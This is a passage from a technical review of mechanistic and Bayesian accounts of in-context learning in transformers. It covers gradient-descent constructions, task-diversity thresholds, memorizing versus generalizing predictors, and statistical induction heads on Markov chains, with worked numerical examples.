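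The transformers' predictions also depended on depth. On noise-free data, a 16-layer transformer agreed closely with least squares, and with fewer than eight examples its predictions matched those of the smallest weights that fit the examples, as the prior requires. One-layer transformers were closest to a single gradient step, though not close in absolute terms. Those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. The ridge-like predictions were not Bayesian, because the correct penalty is zero when there is no noise. Gradient descent that stops early also keeps weights small, so its predictions could look much like those of ridge regression.

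The deep networks in the two studies may make the same predictions. Repeated gradient steps from zero converge to the least-squares answer that a direct solution gives, so the final output can't show which method a network used. Akyürek and colleagues proved that transformers can implement either method, and looked for traces of them inside trained networks with probes, which are simple models trained to read a quantity from the activations. The probes could recover Xᵀy from about layer 7 and the least-squares weights from about layer 12. This order makes sense for a regression algorithm, but it doesn't distinguish gradient descent from the direct solution, because both use Xᵀy. A successful probe also doesn't show that the rest of the network uses the quantity the probe reads.

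### Two rules that agree until the inputs change

A one-dimensional example shows why agreement between predictions is limited evidence about mechanism. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.25, so the ridge penalty is 0.25. After one data point, the posterior mean of the weight is xy/(x² + 0.25). A single gradient step from zero on half the squared error, with step size 0.8, gives 0.8xy.

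| Data point | Posterior mean of the weight | Weight after one gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| x = 2, y = 2 | 0.94 | 3.2 |

The two rules agree for every y when x is 1 or −1, giving 0.8y at x = 1 and −0.8y at x = −1. If a researcher tested a network only on one-example prompts with these inputs, no amount of data could show which rule it followed, but a single prompt with x = 2 would distinguish them.

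The Bayesian rule can be written as a gradient step of size 1/(x² + 0.25), which is 0.8 at x = 1 but only about 0.24 at x = 2. Its step size depends on the prompt, whereas a single linear attention layer has a fixed step size in its weights. Von Oswald and colleagues ran the same kind of test by widening the range of inputs, and their layer failed in the way expected of a fixed gradient step.

If the network had trained only on inputs of 1 and −1, it could have made perfect Bayesian predictions in training and still been wrong at x = 2, because the loss does not constrain predictions for inputs that never occur.

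Passing the test wouldn't rule out gradient descent either, because a deeper network could take smaller steps and include the ridge penalty in the loss. With step size 0.2, the weight at x = 2 goes from 0 to 0.8, 0.92 and 0.938, and converges to the posterior mean of 0.941. At x = 1 it also converges to the posterior mean, but takes ten steps to come within 0.05 of it. Without the penalty, extra steps can make the prediction less Bayesian. At x = 1, a second step of size 0.8 moves the weight from the posterior mean of 0.8 to 0.96, toward the least-squares value of 1.

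### Gradient descent as a way to compute the posterior predictive

The construction of Kang and colleagues extends this idea from a single weight to Gaussian processes. In a Gaussian process, a kernel κ(x, x′) measures how similar the function's values should be at two inputs. Let G contain the kernel values between the examples and k those between the examples and the query x_q. With Y for the observed outputs and σ² for the noise variance, the posterior predictive has

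mean = kᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹Y

variance = κ(x_q, x_q) + σ² − kᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹k

The difficult part is the inverse. Their network approaches it through repeated updates, one per layer, to a running estimate u:

u(x) ← (1 − ησ²) u(x) + η Σ_i κ(x_i, x) (v_i − u(x_i))

The sum weights each example's remaining error by its similarity to x, so an attention layer can compute it. The factor 1 − ησ² acts as the ridge penalty by shrinking the estimate at every step. The estimate at the query converges to the predictive mean when v holds the observed outputs, and to the term subtracted in the variance formula when v holds the entries of k. The layers can run both calculations in parallel, and a small multilayer perceptron then converts the mean and variance into probabilities.

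In the one-dimensional example, with the data point x = 1, y = 1 and a query at x = 1, both calculations give 0.8. The predictive mean is therefore 0.8 and the variance is 1 + 0.25 − 0.8 = 0.45, of which 0.2 comes from uncertainty about the weight and 0.25 from noise. A single gradient step on the squared error gives the mean but not the variance.

A network that worked this way would be doing gradient descent and Bayesian prediction at once. It would also partly satisfy the computation claim, because its activations would contain the mean and variance that fully specify the Gaussian forecast, and later layers would use both to produce the output.

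The updates in this construction are guaranteed to converge only if the step size is below 2/(λ₁ + σ²), where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of G. For the kernels and random inputs that Kang and colleagues analyse, λ₁ grows in proportion to the number of examples, so a network whose step size suits short prompts can diverge on long ones. Normalised attention removes this dependence on prompt length by dividing each update by the total similarity, which explains why their normalised networks stayed stable on prompts longer than any in training. Long prompts still need more layers. In their analysis of a common smooth kernel, the depth that guarantees a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples.

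In their experiments, errors fell with depth and rose with longer prompts, as predicted. However, the trained networks kept the construction's pattern of zero and nonzero weights. Training can therefore tune a solver of this kind, but nobody has shown that an unrestricted transformer would learn one. Kang and colleagues list this among the open problems.

### When the prior is not centred on zero

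In all these examples the prior mean was zero, so descent from zero also started from the prior mean. If the prior mean is 2 instead and the variances stay the same, the posterior mean after the data point x = 1, y = 1 is (1 + 0.25 × 2)/1.25 = 1.2. A gradient step of size 0.8 from 2 also gives 1.2, but the same step from zero still gives 0.8. One-step descent can match the Bayesian answer here only if it starts from the prior mean. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the query token must therefore contain the initial prediction, with its sign reversed, before the attention layer runs.

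Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*. They added an initial guess about the query to the input of a linear attention layer with several heads, and proved an upper bound on how many heads the task needs. In their experiments, a performance gap remained between this layer and one gradient step. To address it, they proposed a single-head layer with a trainable initial guess, and supported the proposal with theory and regression experiments. Their result limits the earlier equivalence without refuting it, because the failure comes from the starting point of the descent.

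The non-zero case is probably more relevant to language models, which have strong prior expectations for most prompts. Xie, Yuan and colleagues also found that giving existing language models an initial guess improved their performance on a semantic similarity task. But this improvement is weak evidence about how the unmodified models learn from their prompts.

### The dispute over language models

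The claim that language models do this in practice dates from 2022, when Dai and colleagues argued in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that GPT models in effect fine-tune themselves on the prompt. Fine-tuning means further training a model's own weights on examples of a task, so this is a bolder claim than saying that the model trains a small regression model inside its activations.

Their argument starts from a linear layer whose weights have changed from W₀ to W₀ + ΔW through gradient descent. If e_i is the error signal from training input x_i, scaled by the learning rate, the layer's output for a new input x is

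(W₀ + ΔW)x = W₀x + Σ_i e_i (x_i · x)

Without the softmax, attention to the prompt's examples also adds a sum of vectors, each weighted by a dot product. Dai and colleagues therefore treat the value vectors as "meta-gradients". The resemblance to gradient descent is looser than in the regression construction, where each value vector is the prediction error on one example, which makes the sum the gradient of a particular loss. In a GPT model, the value vectors are whatever the value matrix produces, and the derivation doesn't connect them to any loss, so a linear attention head that only copied tokens would fit the description equally well.

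The paper also compared in-context learning with actual fine-tuning in GPT models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on six classification datasets. In-context learning also got right 86% of the examples that fine-tuning corrected in the smaller model, and 89% in the larger. This large overlap is unsurprising, because in-context learning was much more accurate in most of these comparisons. On the SST2 sentiment dataset, for example, the smaller model reached 92.7% accuracy with examples in the prompt and 73.9% after fine-tuning.

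A second comparison used cosine similarity to measure whether the two methods changed the attention outputs in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger, while random changes scored about zero. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a flaw in this measure. Dai and colleagues had normalised the vectors before subtracting the output without examples, which leaves part of that shared output in both differences. Two unrelated random changes can then score 0.25 if they are large enough. Without the normalisation, the smaller model's average fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

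Deutch and colleagues then ran the comparison on untrained transformers, which can't learn in context. On the five datasets they report, the untrained transformers scored 0.09 on average for attention outputs, the same as the trained model. On a corrected measure of attention weights, the trained model scored 0.22 and the untrained ones 0.15. The evidence for self-fine-tuning therefore largely disappears on the first measure and is weak on the second.

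Deutch and colleagues also point out that a layer's output in a forward pass can depend only on earlier layers, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning a layer's gradient also depends on later layers. When they gave each layer its own loss, so that updates no longer needed information from later layers, the similarity of attention outputs rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low. They criticize the claim that a model fine-tunes itself, but note that a looser correspondence could still hold. The regression results concern a small implicit model, for which the restriction to earlier layers often causes no difficulty.

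Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue against extending the results on regression networks to language models. The earlier work showed that some weights can implement gradient descent and that training on regression prompts can find them, but it doesn't follow that training on ordinary text leads to such weights. They calculate that the key and query matrices in von Oswald and colleagues' construction would be more than 99.99% zeros at the size of LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, and find far fewer near-zero weights in the real model. This sparsity objection is weaker than it looks, because the construction only requires certain products of matrices to have the right form, and two dense matrices can have a sparse product.

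Their argument from order is better. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result whatever order the examples are in. When eight examples from a news classification dataset were put in ten different orders, LLaMA-7B's predictions varied more under in-context learning than after gradient descent or either of two other training methods whose results can depend on order. This rules out exact batch gradient descent, though a transformer that reads from left to right could still make gradient-like updates that depend on order. The same sensitivity is an equal problem for a Bayesian account that treats the examples as exchangeable.

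Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on one to eight examples and compared its ten most probable next tokens with those from in-context learning. The two sets overlapped less than those from two in-context runs with the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning only the value matrix of a single layer, as a rough stand-in for an implicit model, gave no better match. However, most pairs of models fine-tuned with different learning rates or training lengths also overlapped little, so low overlap alone can't show that two models learned by different algorithms. The researchers couldn't search every possible implicit model, and they conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

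Work since 2025 has extended the theory more than it has answered these objections. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes in its subtitle that transformers may learn to classify in context by kernel gradient descent, which replaces the dot product between inputs with a more general measure of similarity. *Learning without training* (2025) still describes implicit gradient descent as a prominent hypothesis, but notes that studies of standard transformers have mostly used prompts made of input-output pairs. The most direct recent evidence on language models favours a different account. According to *When Context Sticks* (2026), Yin and Steinhardt compared several models and found that in the larger ones, learning from a few examples depends mainly on the attention heads that carry function vectors. A fitting procedure could in principle produce such a vector, but nobody has yet shown a pretrained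 language model building one by gradient steps.

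## Small transformers trained on a known set of tasks: which prior do their predictions follow?

Researchers who train a small transformer from scratch on tasks they generated know the task distribution, so they can calculate the exact Bayesian answer to any prompt. They can also choose the tasks so that two sensible priors give different answers. One prior contains only the tasks in the training data, while the other covers the whole distribution those tasks came from. Minimizing the training loss should lead to predictions that follow the first prior, but trained transformers often follow the second.

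### A fixed list of regression tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on linear regression in eight dimensions, with up to 16 examples per prompt and a noise variance of 0.25. They drew M weight vectors, one per task, from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and kept the same list throughout training. Each training prompt used one vector from the list with new inputs and new noise, so no prompt was repeated. A standard run had 128 million prompts, or about 3,900 per task for a list of 32,768 tasks.

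A Bayesian who knew the list would use the dMMSE estimator (short for discrete minimum mean squared error). It averages the listed weight vectors according to how well each one fits the examples:

ŵ = Σ_i p_i w_i, where p_i = exp(−E_i/2σ²) / Σ_l exp(−E_l/2σ²)

Here E_i is the sum of task i's squared errors on the examples so far, σ² is the noise variance, and p_i is the posterior probability of task i.

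Suppose a one-dimensional task list contains only w = 0.5 and w = −1, and the prompt has the single point x = 1, y = 1. The squared errors are 0.25 and 4, so the likelihoods are in the ratio e^(−0.5) to e^(−8). The first task gets 99.9% of the posterior, and the dMMSE estimate is about 0.50. Ridge regression with a prior variance of 1 gives 0.8. After 16 copies of the same point, ridge gives 0.98, but dMMSE can never exceed 0.5 because no listed task has a larger weight.

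The predictions of the main network, an eight-layer transformer, closely matched those of dMMSE for lists of up to about 64 tasks. The network was nearly optimal on the listed tasks and poor on new ones. With longer lists, its predictions moved towards those of ridge, and it did much better than dMMSE on new tasks. But it no longer matched dMMSE's loss on the listed tasks, which is the lowest possible.

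Longer lists leave fewer prompts per task, so the drift might only mean that the network had not finished learning the list. To check, the researchers doubled and quadrupled the number of prompts in each training batch. For lists of 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, the extra data moved predictions away from ridge, as expected if the network was still learning the list. For lists of 32,768 tasks or more, it moved them closer to ridge. Doubling the number of training steps instead gave the same turning point, between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks, which is called the task-diversity threshold. The drift towards ridge begins at far fewer tasks, but above the threshold more training strengthens it instead of reversing it.

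A smaller, four-layer network had a threshold between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks, and training it for four times as many steps didn't move the threshold. With fewer tasks, the network's predictions first approached ridge and later turned back towards dMMSE. With more tasks, they moved closer to ridge throughout training.

Rough memory of a long task list doesn't explain the results. Raventós and colleagues compared the transformer with a smoothed dMMSE, which replaces each listed task with a small Gaussian cloud, using the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. From 2^13 tasks upwards, the transformer still did better on new tasks than this estimator. A built-in preference for ridge doesn't explain the results either. When the tasks came from a Laplace distribution, for which ridge is not optimal, the threshold fell in the same range, and beyond it the networks approached the best estimator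 for Laplace tasks.

The threshold also grew slowly as the problem got harder, doubling each time the dimension doubled, from roughly 2^14 tasks in 8 dimensions to 2^15 in 16 and 2^16 in 32. The number of tasks needed to cover the space of tasks grows exponentially with dimension, so the networks generalised from task lists far too sparse for dMMSE to resemble ridge regression.

### What "non-Bayesian" means here

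Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour beyond the threshold non-Bayesian because the model's predictions there don't match dMMSE, the Bayesian predictor for the list of training tasks. They use the list as the prior because it is the training distribution. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reply that ridge is also a Bayesian predictor, whose prior is the distribution that generated the list. They think the useful question is which assumptions make in-context learning Bayesian.

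The experimenters fixed the Gaussian prior before training, so they did not choose it afterwards to fit the networks' predictions. When they replaced it with a Laplace distribution, the predictions changed accordingly.

But the original reason for expecting Bayesian predictions, that they minimise the training loss, doesn't support this reply. When every training prompt comes from a finite list of tasks, minimising the loss explains why a network would match dMMSE but not why it would match ridge. Something else, such as the architecture or the optimiser, must explain why its predictions follow the broader prior. Raventós and colleagues suspect some form of implicit regularisation, a tendency of training to favour some solutions without an explicit penalty. In their experiments, an explicit penalty on large weights did lower the threshold, though it also made predictions worse.

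The results also rule out strict retrieval for networks beyond the threshold, at least on these tasks. The researchers tested networks on tasks halfway between two listed ones. The network trained on 32 listed tasks did as poorly as dMMSE, while the one trained on 32,768 did as well as ridge. It could not have matched ridge if the examples could only select a task from a stored list.

### Memorizing and generalizing predictors

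Wurgaft and colleagues tried to explain why a network would learn the broader prior at all, and why it sometimes stops following it later. In three settings, they compared transformers with two Bayesian predictors. The one they call the memorizing predictor has a prior over only the listed tasks, and the one they call the generalizing predictor uses the distribution behind the list as its prior.

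| Setting | Prompt | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urns | Balls drawn with replacement from one urn | Averages the training urns, weighted by their fit to the draws | Counts each type of ball and adds one |
| Linear regression | Noisy input-output pairs | dMMSE | Ridge |
| Classification | Noisy items with labels of 0 or 1, then a new noisy version of one item without its label | Compares the last item with the training items and ignores the rest of the prompt | Compares the last item with the others in the prompt and uses their labels |

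With m types of ball, the generalizing forecast for a type seen k times in n draws is (1 + k)/(m + n), which is the coin formula when m = 2.

The lists had between 4 and 4,096 tasks. In all three settings, the networks memorized short lists but generalized when trained on longer ones. With lists of intermediate length, they generalized early in training and later switched to memorizing, a pattern known as transient generalization.

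To predict these changes, the researchers describe a network's forecast as a weighted average:

forecast = s × memorizing forecast + (1 − s) × generalizing forecast

If the two predictors give 0.50 and 0.80, for example, a share s of one half gives 0.65. The share is s = 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is on the listed tasks. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two predictors. In theory, a predictor's complexity is the length of the shortest program that implements it. This length can't be computed in general, so the researchers compressed each predictor's code and stored data and used the size of the smallest file. The memorizing predictor's file includes a table of all the tasks, so it grows with the number of tasks.

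The formula treats training as a tradeoff between fit and simplicity. Early on, the complexity term dominates and the network generalizes. The loss term grows with training, though sublinearly in N, and can eventually favour memorizing. A longer list makes the table more complex, which delays the switch to memorizing.

For each combination of settings, such as prompt length and network width, the researchers trained networks on 11 lists of different lengths. They fitted three numbers, α, β and γ, to the networks' outputs on 80% of the combinations of list length and training time, and kept the rest for testing. Over 72 such sets of conditions, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in regression predictions. The average rank correlation for urns was 0.97, and the average agreement in classification was 0.92. The method didn't need access to the weights. An earlier method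 that fits a separate share to every condition would often have needed more than 900 numbers for one set.

Some of this success comes from the choice of the two predictors, because a network that is always near or between them is easy to approximate. The achievement is predicting where the network lies between the two with only three fitted numbers. Removing any of these numbers made the fit worse.

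The formula also predicted that the time needed to switch to memorizing would grow faster than the number of tasks. To test this, the researchers trained on lists of up to 128 urns for 100,000 steps, on 256 urns for 2 million and on 512 urns for 10 million. The results broadly agreed with the prediction, although the switching times for 256 and 512 urns departed from the formula.

The formula also doesn't apply to the earliest part of training, when neither predictor describes the network. With a constant learning rate, some networks stopped short of complete memorization, which the theory doesn't predict. In three classification conditions, the size of the compressed files was a poor measure of what is simple for a transformer, so the researchers multiplied the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five to make the formula fit.

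Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute that networks beyond the task-diversity threshold only become more like ridge as they train. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the network moved closer to both predictors during training, but it approached dMMSE faster. They think the network would probably switch to memorizing with enough training.

This doesn't clearly refute Raventós and colleagues, because they measured the absolute distance to ridge, and that distance was falling in these runs too. Their smaller network, with activation vectors as wide as those in Wurgaft and colleagues' networks, had a threshold above 2,048 tasks, so lists of 256 or 512 would have been below it. Wurgaft and colleagues also used much less noise, with a variance of about 0.03 instead of 0.25, which makes it easier to identify a listed task. It is still unknown whether a network trained on 32,768 tasks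 would return to dMMSE after far more training.

### Inference within a prompt and a description of training

The word "Bayesian" refers to two processes in this work. The first is inference within a prompt, where the hypotheses are tasks, the evidence is the examples, and the network's weights stay fixed. Both dMMSE and ridge describe this process. The second is training, where, in Wurgaft and colleagues' account, the hypotheses are the two predictors and the evidence is the training data. Their account doesn't require the optimiser to calculate a posterior. It is a formula for how training proceeds, and the same kind of formula could describe a shift between two predictors that were not Bayesian.

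The formula also leaves out something that a full Bayesian would do within a prompt. Training sets the share s, and the examples in the prompt don't change it. A Bayesian who was unsure whether a task came from the list would let the examples decide. Take the two-task list above and a Gaussian prior with variance 1, give each a share of one half, and repeat the point x = 1, y = 1 in the prompt. The estimated weights are:

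| Copies of the point | dMMSE | Ridge | Average with fixed shares | Average with updated shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

After 16 copies, the data are about 450 times as probable under the Gaussian prior as under the list, so the updated average is almost the same as ridge, while the fixed average stays far below it. Prompts from new tasks would therefore be a good test of whether the share stays fixed, but the researchers fitted their formula only to prompts from listed tasks and leave new tasks to future work.

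Transformers can update such shares within a prompt when their training data call for it. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, trained a 12-layer transformer on a mixture of two families of ten-dimensional regression tasks. The first weight was always 3 in one family and −3 in the other, and the remaining nine came from a standard Gaussian. Each prompt had new weights, so there was no list to memorize. The Bayesian prediction is

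ŷ = β₁ŷ₁ + β₂ŷ₂

where ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the posterior means for the two families. Each β is proportional to the family's frequency in training multiplied by the probability of the prompt under that family, and the two add up to 1.

The transformer's error nearly matched the Bayesian predictor's at every prompt length. Because different rules can have the same average error, the researchers also had the network predict outputs for 20 new inputs and solved for the weight vector that would produce those predictions. The recovered weights were also nearly identical to the Bayesian ones. This is strong evidence that the transformer's predictions match the Bayesian predictor's.

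Panwar and colleagues also use their formula to argue that a model doesn't first recognise the task and then solve it, but does both in an intertwined way. However, a network could give the same outputs whether it calculated the two shares in its early layers and the predictions in its later ones, or calculated everything together. The outputs therefore can't show whether the steps are intertwined or, as Zhang and colleagues claim, separate.

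Another experiment tested whether in-context learning has its own preference for simple functions. The tasks were sums of waves with different frequencies, and low frequencies counted as simple. When all frequencies were equally common in training, the transformer showed no preference. It preferred low frequencies only when they were more common in training. On these tasks, the preference came from the prior the network had learned. The simplicity preference in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula is different because it affects which predictor training finds.

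### Predicting responses to a changed source

A reference that fits ordinary test prompts might still fail when something about the source changes. Feder and Urbanke therefore tested several situations besides scrambled labels. For each, they used the posterior predictive to work out how a transformer should respond, then measured its response. Their sources had new parameters for every sequence, so, as in the mixture experiment, the transformer had no list to memorize.

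In one test, the source changed in the middle of a sequence. Each token was a pair of coordinates, and each coordinate followed its own Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. After 256 tokens, one or both coordinates switched to new transition probabilities without any signal. A Bayesian predictor that assumes a constant source keeps mixing old evidence with new, so it recovers slowly. Its extra loss adds up across the coordinates, so changing both should add twice as much loss as changing one. After 1,024 tokens, the predicted extra loss for two changes was 0.345 bits per token, and the transformer's was 0.350.

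Feder and Urbanke point out that any predictor that treats each coordinate separately and in the same way would show this doubling. The transformer's loss also stayed close to the Bayesian predictor's through the jump at the change and the slow recovery. This is better evidence, because a predictor that gave less weight to old tokens should have recovered faster.

Other tests stayed within the training distribution and looked at predictions made when a token first appears, before the sequence has shown directly what tends to follow it. In one family of sources, all tokens shared a general tendency towards certain successors, so what had followed other tokens still offered a clue. Eight-layer transformers used this clue and came within 0.015 bits of the Bayesian predictor. Simple token counts were not enough to do this, and in one setting a predictor based on them lost 0.211 bits relative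 to the Bayesian predictor, while the transformer lost 0.012. In a second family, the tokens shared no such tendency, and a transformer trained on it correctly gave all successors almost equal probability.

The last test measured how much it helps to predict the next token by copying what followed the current token earlier in the sequence. The researchers trained one transformer on ordered sequences and another on shuffled ones, which keep the token frequencies but remove the information about which token follows which. They then gave both the same ordered sequences. In one setting where order mattered, the transformer trained on ordered sequences had a loss 0.263 bits lower on the prediction after 64 tokens, and the Bayesian calculation gave a difference of 0.262 bits. When order carried no information, looking for it increased the loss both in the transformers and in the Bayesian calculation.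 The calculation thus predicted both when copying would help and by how much, although copying is usually the rival to the Bayesian explanation.

These tests covered only artificial sources with at most 64 symbols and networks of at most 26 million parameters. Within those limits, they are harder to pass by accident than a comparison of average losses, because the transformer must do exactly as badly as the Bayesian predictor in the cases where that predictor does badly.

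### What matching outputs leave undecided

A single Bayesian description can cover different mechanisms. Wurgaft and colleagues' urn networks had only one layer, so they could not contain an ordinary induction head, which needs two. In their classification setting, the generalizing predictor is a form of noisy copying, which an induction head could carry out. They describe the networks in both settings as generalizing, and both showed transient generalization, so a theory about induction heads alone can't explain transient generalization in general.

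Intermediate forecasts are also ambiguous. A forecast of 0.65 after the point x = 1, y = 1 could be an average of dMMSE and ridge, or it could come from ridge alone with a prior variance of about 0.46. More prompts can separate these two explanations. After 16 copies of the point, an average with fixed weights gives 0.74, while ridge with the 0.46 variance gives 0.97. But a network that has separate circuits for the two predictors and adds their weighted outputs would give the same forecast on every prompt as a network that calculates the average in a single procedure.

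Raventós and colleagues examined the weights in a limited way, by averaging those of a network trained on a finite list of tasks with those of a network trained on unlimited tasks. The averaged network's training loss was only slightly higher than the mean loss of the two originals for lists of about 2^13 tasks or more, but much higher for shorter lists. This suggests that long lists and unlimited tasks lead to closely related solutions, but it doesn't show whether the networks reach the ridge answer by gradient steps or by solving for it directly.

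Feder and Urbanke say that agreement in loss does not establish that a network computes a posterior. They propose checking whether attention selects and adds up the relevant observations and the multilayer perceptrons turn the totals into a forecast. For coin flips, this would be the two-counter program.

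## Inside small transformers: heads that count and representations of the posterior

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) described a counting circuit in small transformers two years before Feder and Urbanke's proposal. The researchers trained networks on sequences generated by Markov chains with two or three symbols, and drew new transition probabilities uniformly at random for each sequence. A network could therefore predict well only by learning those probabilities from the sequence itself.

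Take the sequence A B A B A A B A. The current token is A, and after the four earlier As came B three times and A once. The Bayesian forecast uses a uniform prior over the transition probabilities, known as a flat Dirichlet distribution, which extends the uniform prior for a coin to any number of outcomes. If a symbol has followed the current token c times out of N, and there are k symbols, its predicted probability is

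(c + 1)/(N + k)

For B this is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 2/3, the same estimate as for a coin that has landed heads three times in four tosses. Simpler rules give other answers. A predictor that ignores the sequence gives B a probability of 1/2. A unigram rule, which uses only the overall frequency of each symbol, gives 3/8. A bigram rule, which uses pairs of neighbouring tokens, gives 3/4 if it uses raw frequencies.

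### The circuit, step by step

Edelman and colleagues wrote down weights with which two attention layers compute this raw frequency:

1. Each position starts with a vector that identifies its own token.
2. A head in the first layer attends to the previous position and adds that token's identity. The second position now holds the information "B, preceded by A".
3. A head in the second layer compares the current token, A, with the preceding token recorded at every position. In the example it finds four matches, whose own tokens are B, B, A and B.
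4. Attention weights add up to 1, so each match gets a weight of 1/4. The head copies the four tokens with these weights, which produces 3/4 for B and 1/4 for A.

Steps 2 and 3 are those of an ordinary induction head. The researchers call the trained version a statistical induction head because it estimates how likely each successor is instead of copying one.

The trained networks' attention patterns matched this construction. The first layer attended to the previous token, and the second attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. Networks with a single layer never improved on the unigram rule, even with ten times as much training. One layer was enough for the urn networks of Wurgaft and colleagues because the order of the draws didn't matter. Edelman and colleagues also found that their task does not require multilayer perceptrons.

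### From a raw frequency to a posterior forecast

The head's average of 3/4 is not yet the Bayesian 2/3, but a small addition closes the gap. Suppose every sequence begins with a start marker whose value is an equal mixture of A and B, and the head gives the marker twice the weight of a single match. The total weight is then 4 + 2 = 6, and B gets

(3 + 2 × ½)/6 = 2/3

With k symbols, a marker with k times the weight of a match gives (c + 1)/(N + k) for every set of counts. The prior is then stored in one attention score. A narrower Dirichlet prior that adds 5 to each count instead of 1 would need a marker with five times the weight, and would change the forecast to 8/14, or 0.57. An induction mechanism can therefore make exact posterior predictions.

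It is less clear that the trained networks did so. Edelman and colleagues' construction has no start marker. It also outputs probabilities, whereas a transformer's last step exponentiates its outputs and so needs log probabilities. They propose approximating these by linearly rescaling the frequencies, and report that this can come close to the Bayes-optimal loss. But a rescaled frequency does not depend on the number of observations. Three Bs out of four and 36 out of 48 would lead to the same forecast, while the posterior predictive is 0.67 in the first case and 0.74 in the second.

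The measurements could hardly detect this difference. The researchers compared forecasts at the last token of 100-token sequences, and in a two-symbol chain the current token has typically occurred about 50 times by then. If B followed 36 of 48 earlier occurrences, predicting 0.75 instead of 0.74 increases the expected loss by only 0.0004 bits. The training loss covered every position, so learning the smoothing would have reduced it, but forecasts after four or five occurrences would be a much better test of whether the networks learned it.

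Even the formula (c + 1)/(N + k) differs slightly from the exact Bayesian forecast here, because the first token of each sequence is drawn from the chain's long-run distribution and so carries some information about the chain. In the example, a first token of A suggests a chain that spends much of its time in A. Accounting for this lowers the forecast for B from 0.667 to about 0.643. Edelman and colleagues note that the difference becomes negligible in long sequences.

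*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) notes a further limitation of this study, which assumed unlimited data and did not explore how robust the model is to changes in the prior. If the networks store a prior in their attention scores, training them with a different Dirichlet prior should change their predictions from the same counts. Feder and Urbanke's two transformers trained on coin flips passed a behavioural test of this kind, but it did not locate the prior inside the network.

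Even with exact smoothing, the circuit would not be an example of the computation claim. The second layer's output at one position affects only the forecast at that position, because no later layer uses it. When the next token arrives, the head counts again from the tokens. The network therefore never updates an earlier posterior, and nothing in the circuit represents the posterior for the probability that B follows A, which is the curve 20θ³(1 − θ). A deeper transformer could pass a summary of the evidence to later positions, but this task doesn't require it.

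### How training builds the circuit

The networks learned in stages. Their predictions were uniform at first, quickly approached the unigram rule, stayed there for a long time, and then suddenly shifted to the bigram rule. Edelman and colleagues tracked these stages by measuring the KL divergence between the network's predictions and those of each rule throughout training.

A simplified model with one matrix for the second layer and one vector for the first helps explain the long delay. Looking back one token is useless until the second layer compares the current token with the first layer's output, so the first layer gets no signal to change early in training. Once the second layer starts to give more weight to matches between identical tokens, the first layer gets a clear training signal. Before it concentrates on the previous token, though, it also gives extra weight to tokens at other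 odd distances, such as three or five tokens back. The same pattern appears in the full transformers.

Chen et al. (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, prove that training a two-layer transformer with a feed-forward layer on Markov chains where each token depends on several previous ones leads to a generalized induction head. Edelman and colleagues ran experiments on chains where each token depended on the previous two. Their networks went through unigram and bigram stages before reaching the right rule, and heads in the first layer specialized, with one attending to the previous token and another to the token two back.

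In *Phase Transitions in Attention* (preprint, June 2026), Lavie, Fischer and colleagues explain the suddenness by analysing the previous-token step alone. In their copying task, softmax attention jumped to the right pattern at about 300 training examples, while linear attention approached it gradually. They call their theory Bayesian, but its posterior is a distribution over the network's weights and attention patterns given the training data, so it doesn't describe inference from a prompt.

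Edelman and colleagues changed the training data to test whether the unigram stage helps the network reach the bigram rule. They trained one set of networks only on chains in which every symbol is equally common in the long run, so overall frequencies are useless for prediction. A second set of networks saw the same sequences plus chains in which the next token does not depend on the current one, so only overall frequencies help. These extra chains made up a quarter of the second set's data. The networks trained on them took longer to form the induction head, although they ended with a somewhat lower loss. The unigram rule therefore hinders learning of the bigram rule more than it helps.

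The same experiment included networks trained only on two-symbol chains in which both symbols are equally common. Such a chain must be as likely to switch from A as from B. A Bayesian who knew this would use all seven transitions in the example, six of which are switches, and would predict B with probability (6 + 1)/(7 + 2), or 0.78. An induction head uses only the four transitions from A. On chains without this symmetry, the Bayesian's assumption would cause a permanent error. Yet the networks still predicted well on the full range of chains, and their attention showed an ordinary induction head. As in the regression networks of Raventós and colleagues, the predictions seem to follow a broader prior than the training data. But the researchers did not compare these networks with the exact Bayesian predictor for their training chains, so we don't know how far they depart from it.

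### Four algorithms that compete on Markov chains

Edelman and colleagues drew a new chain for every sequence, so the networks had no fixed list of chains to memorize. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) used a fixed list of 4 to 2,048 chains, each with ten states. They trained a two-layer transformer on 512-token sequences from these chains and compared its predictions with those of four algorithms.

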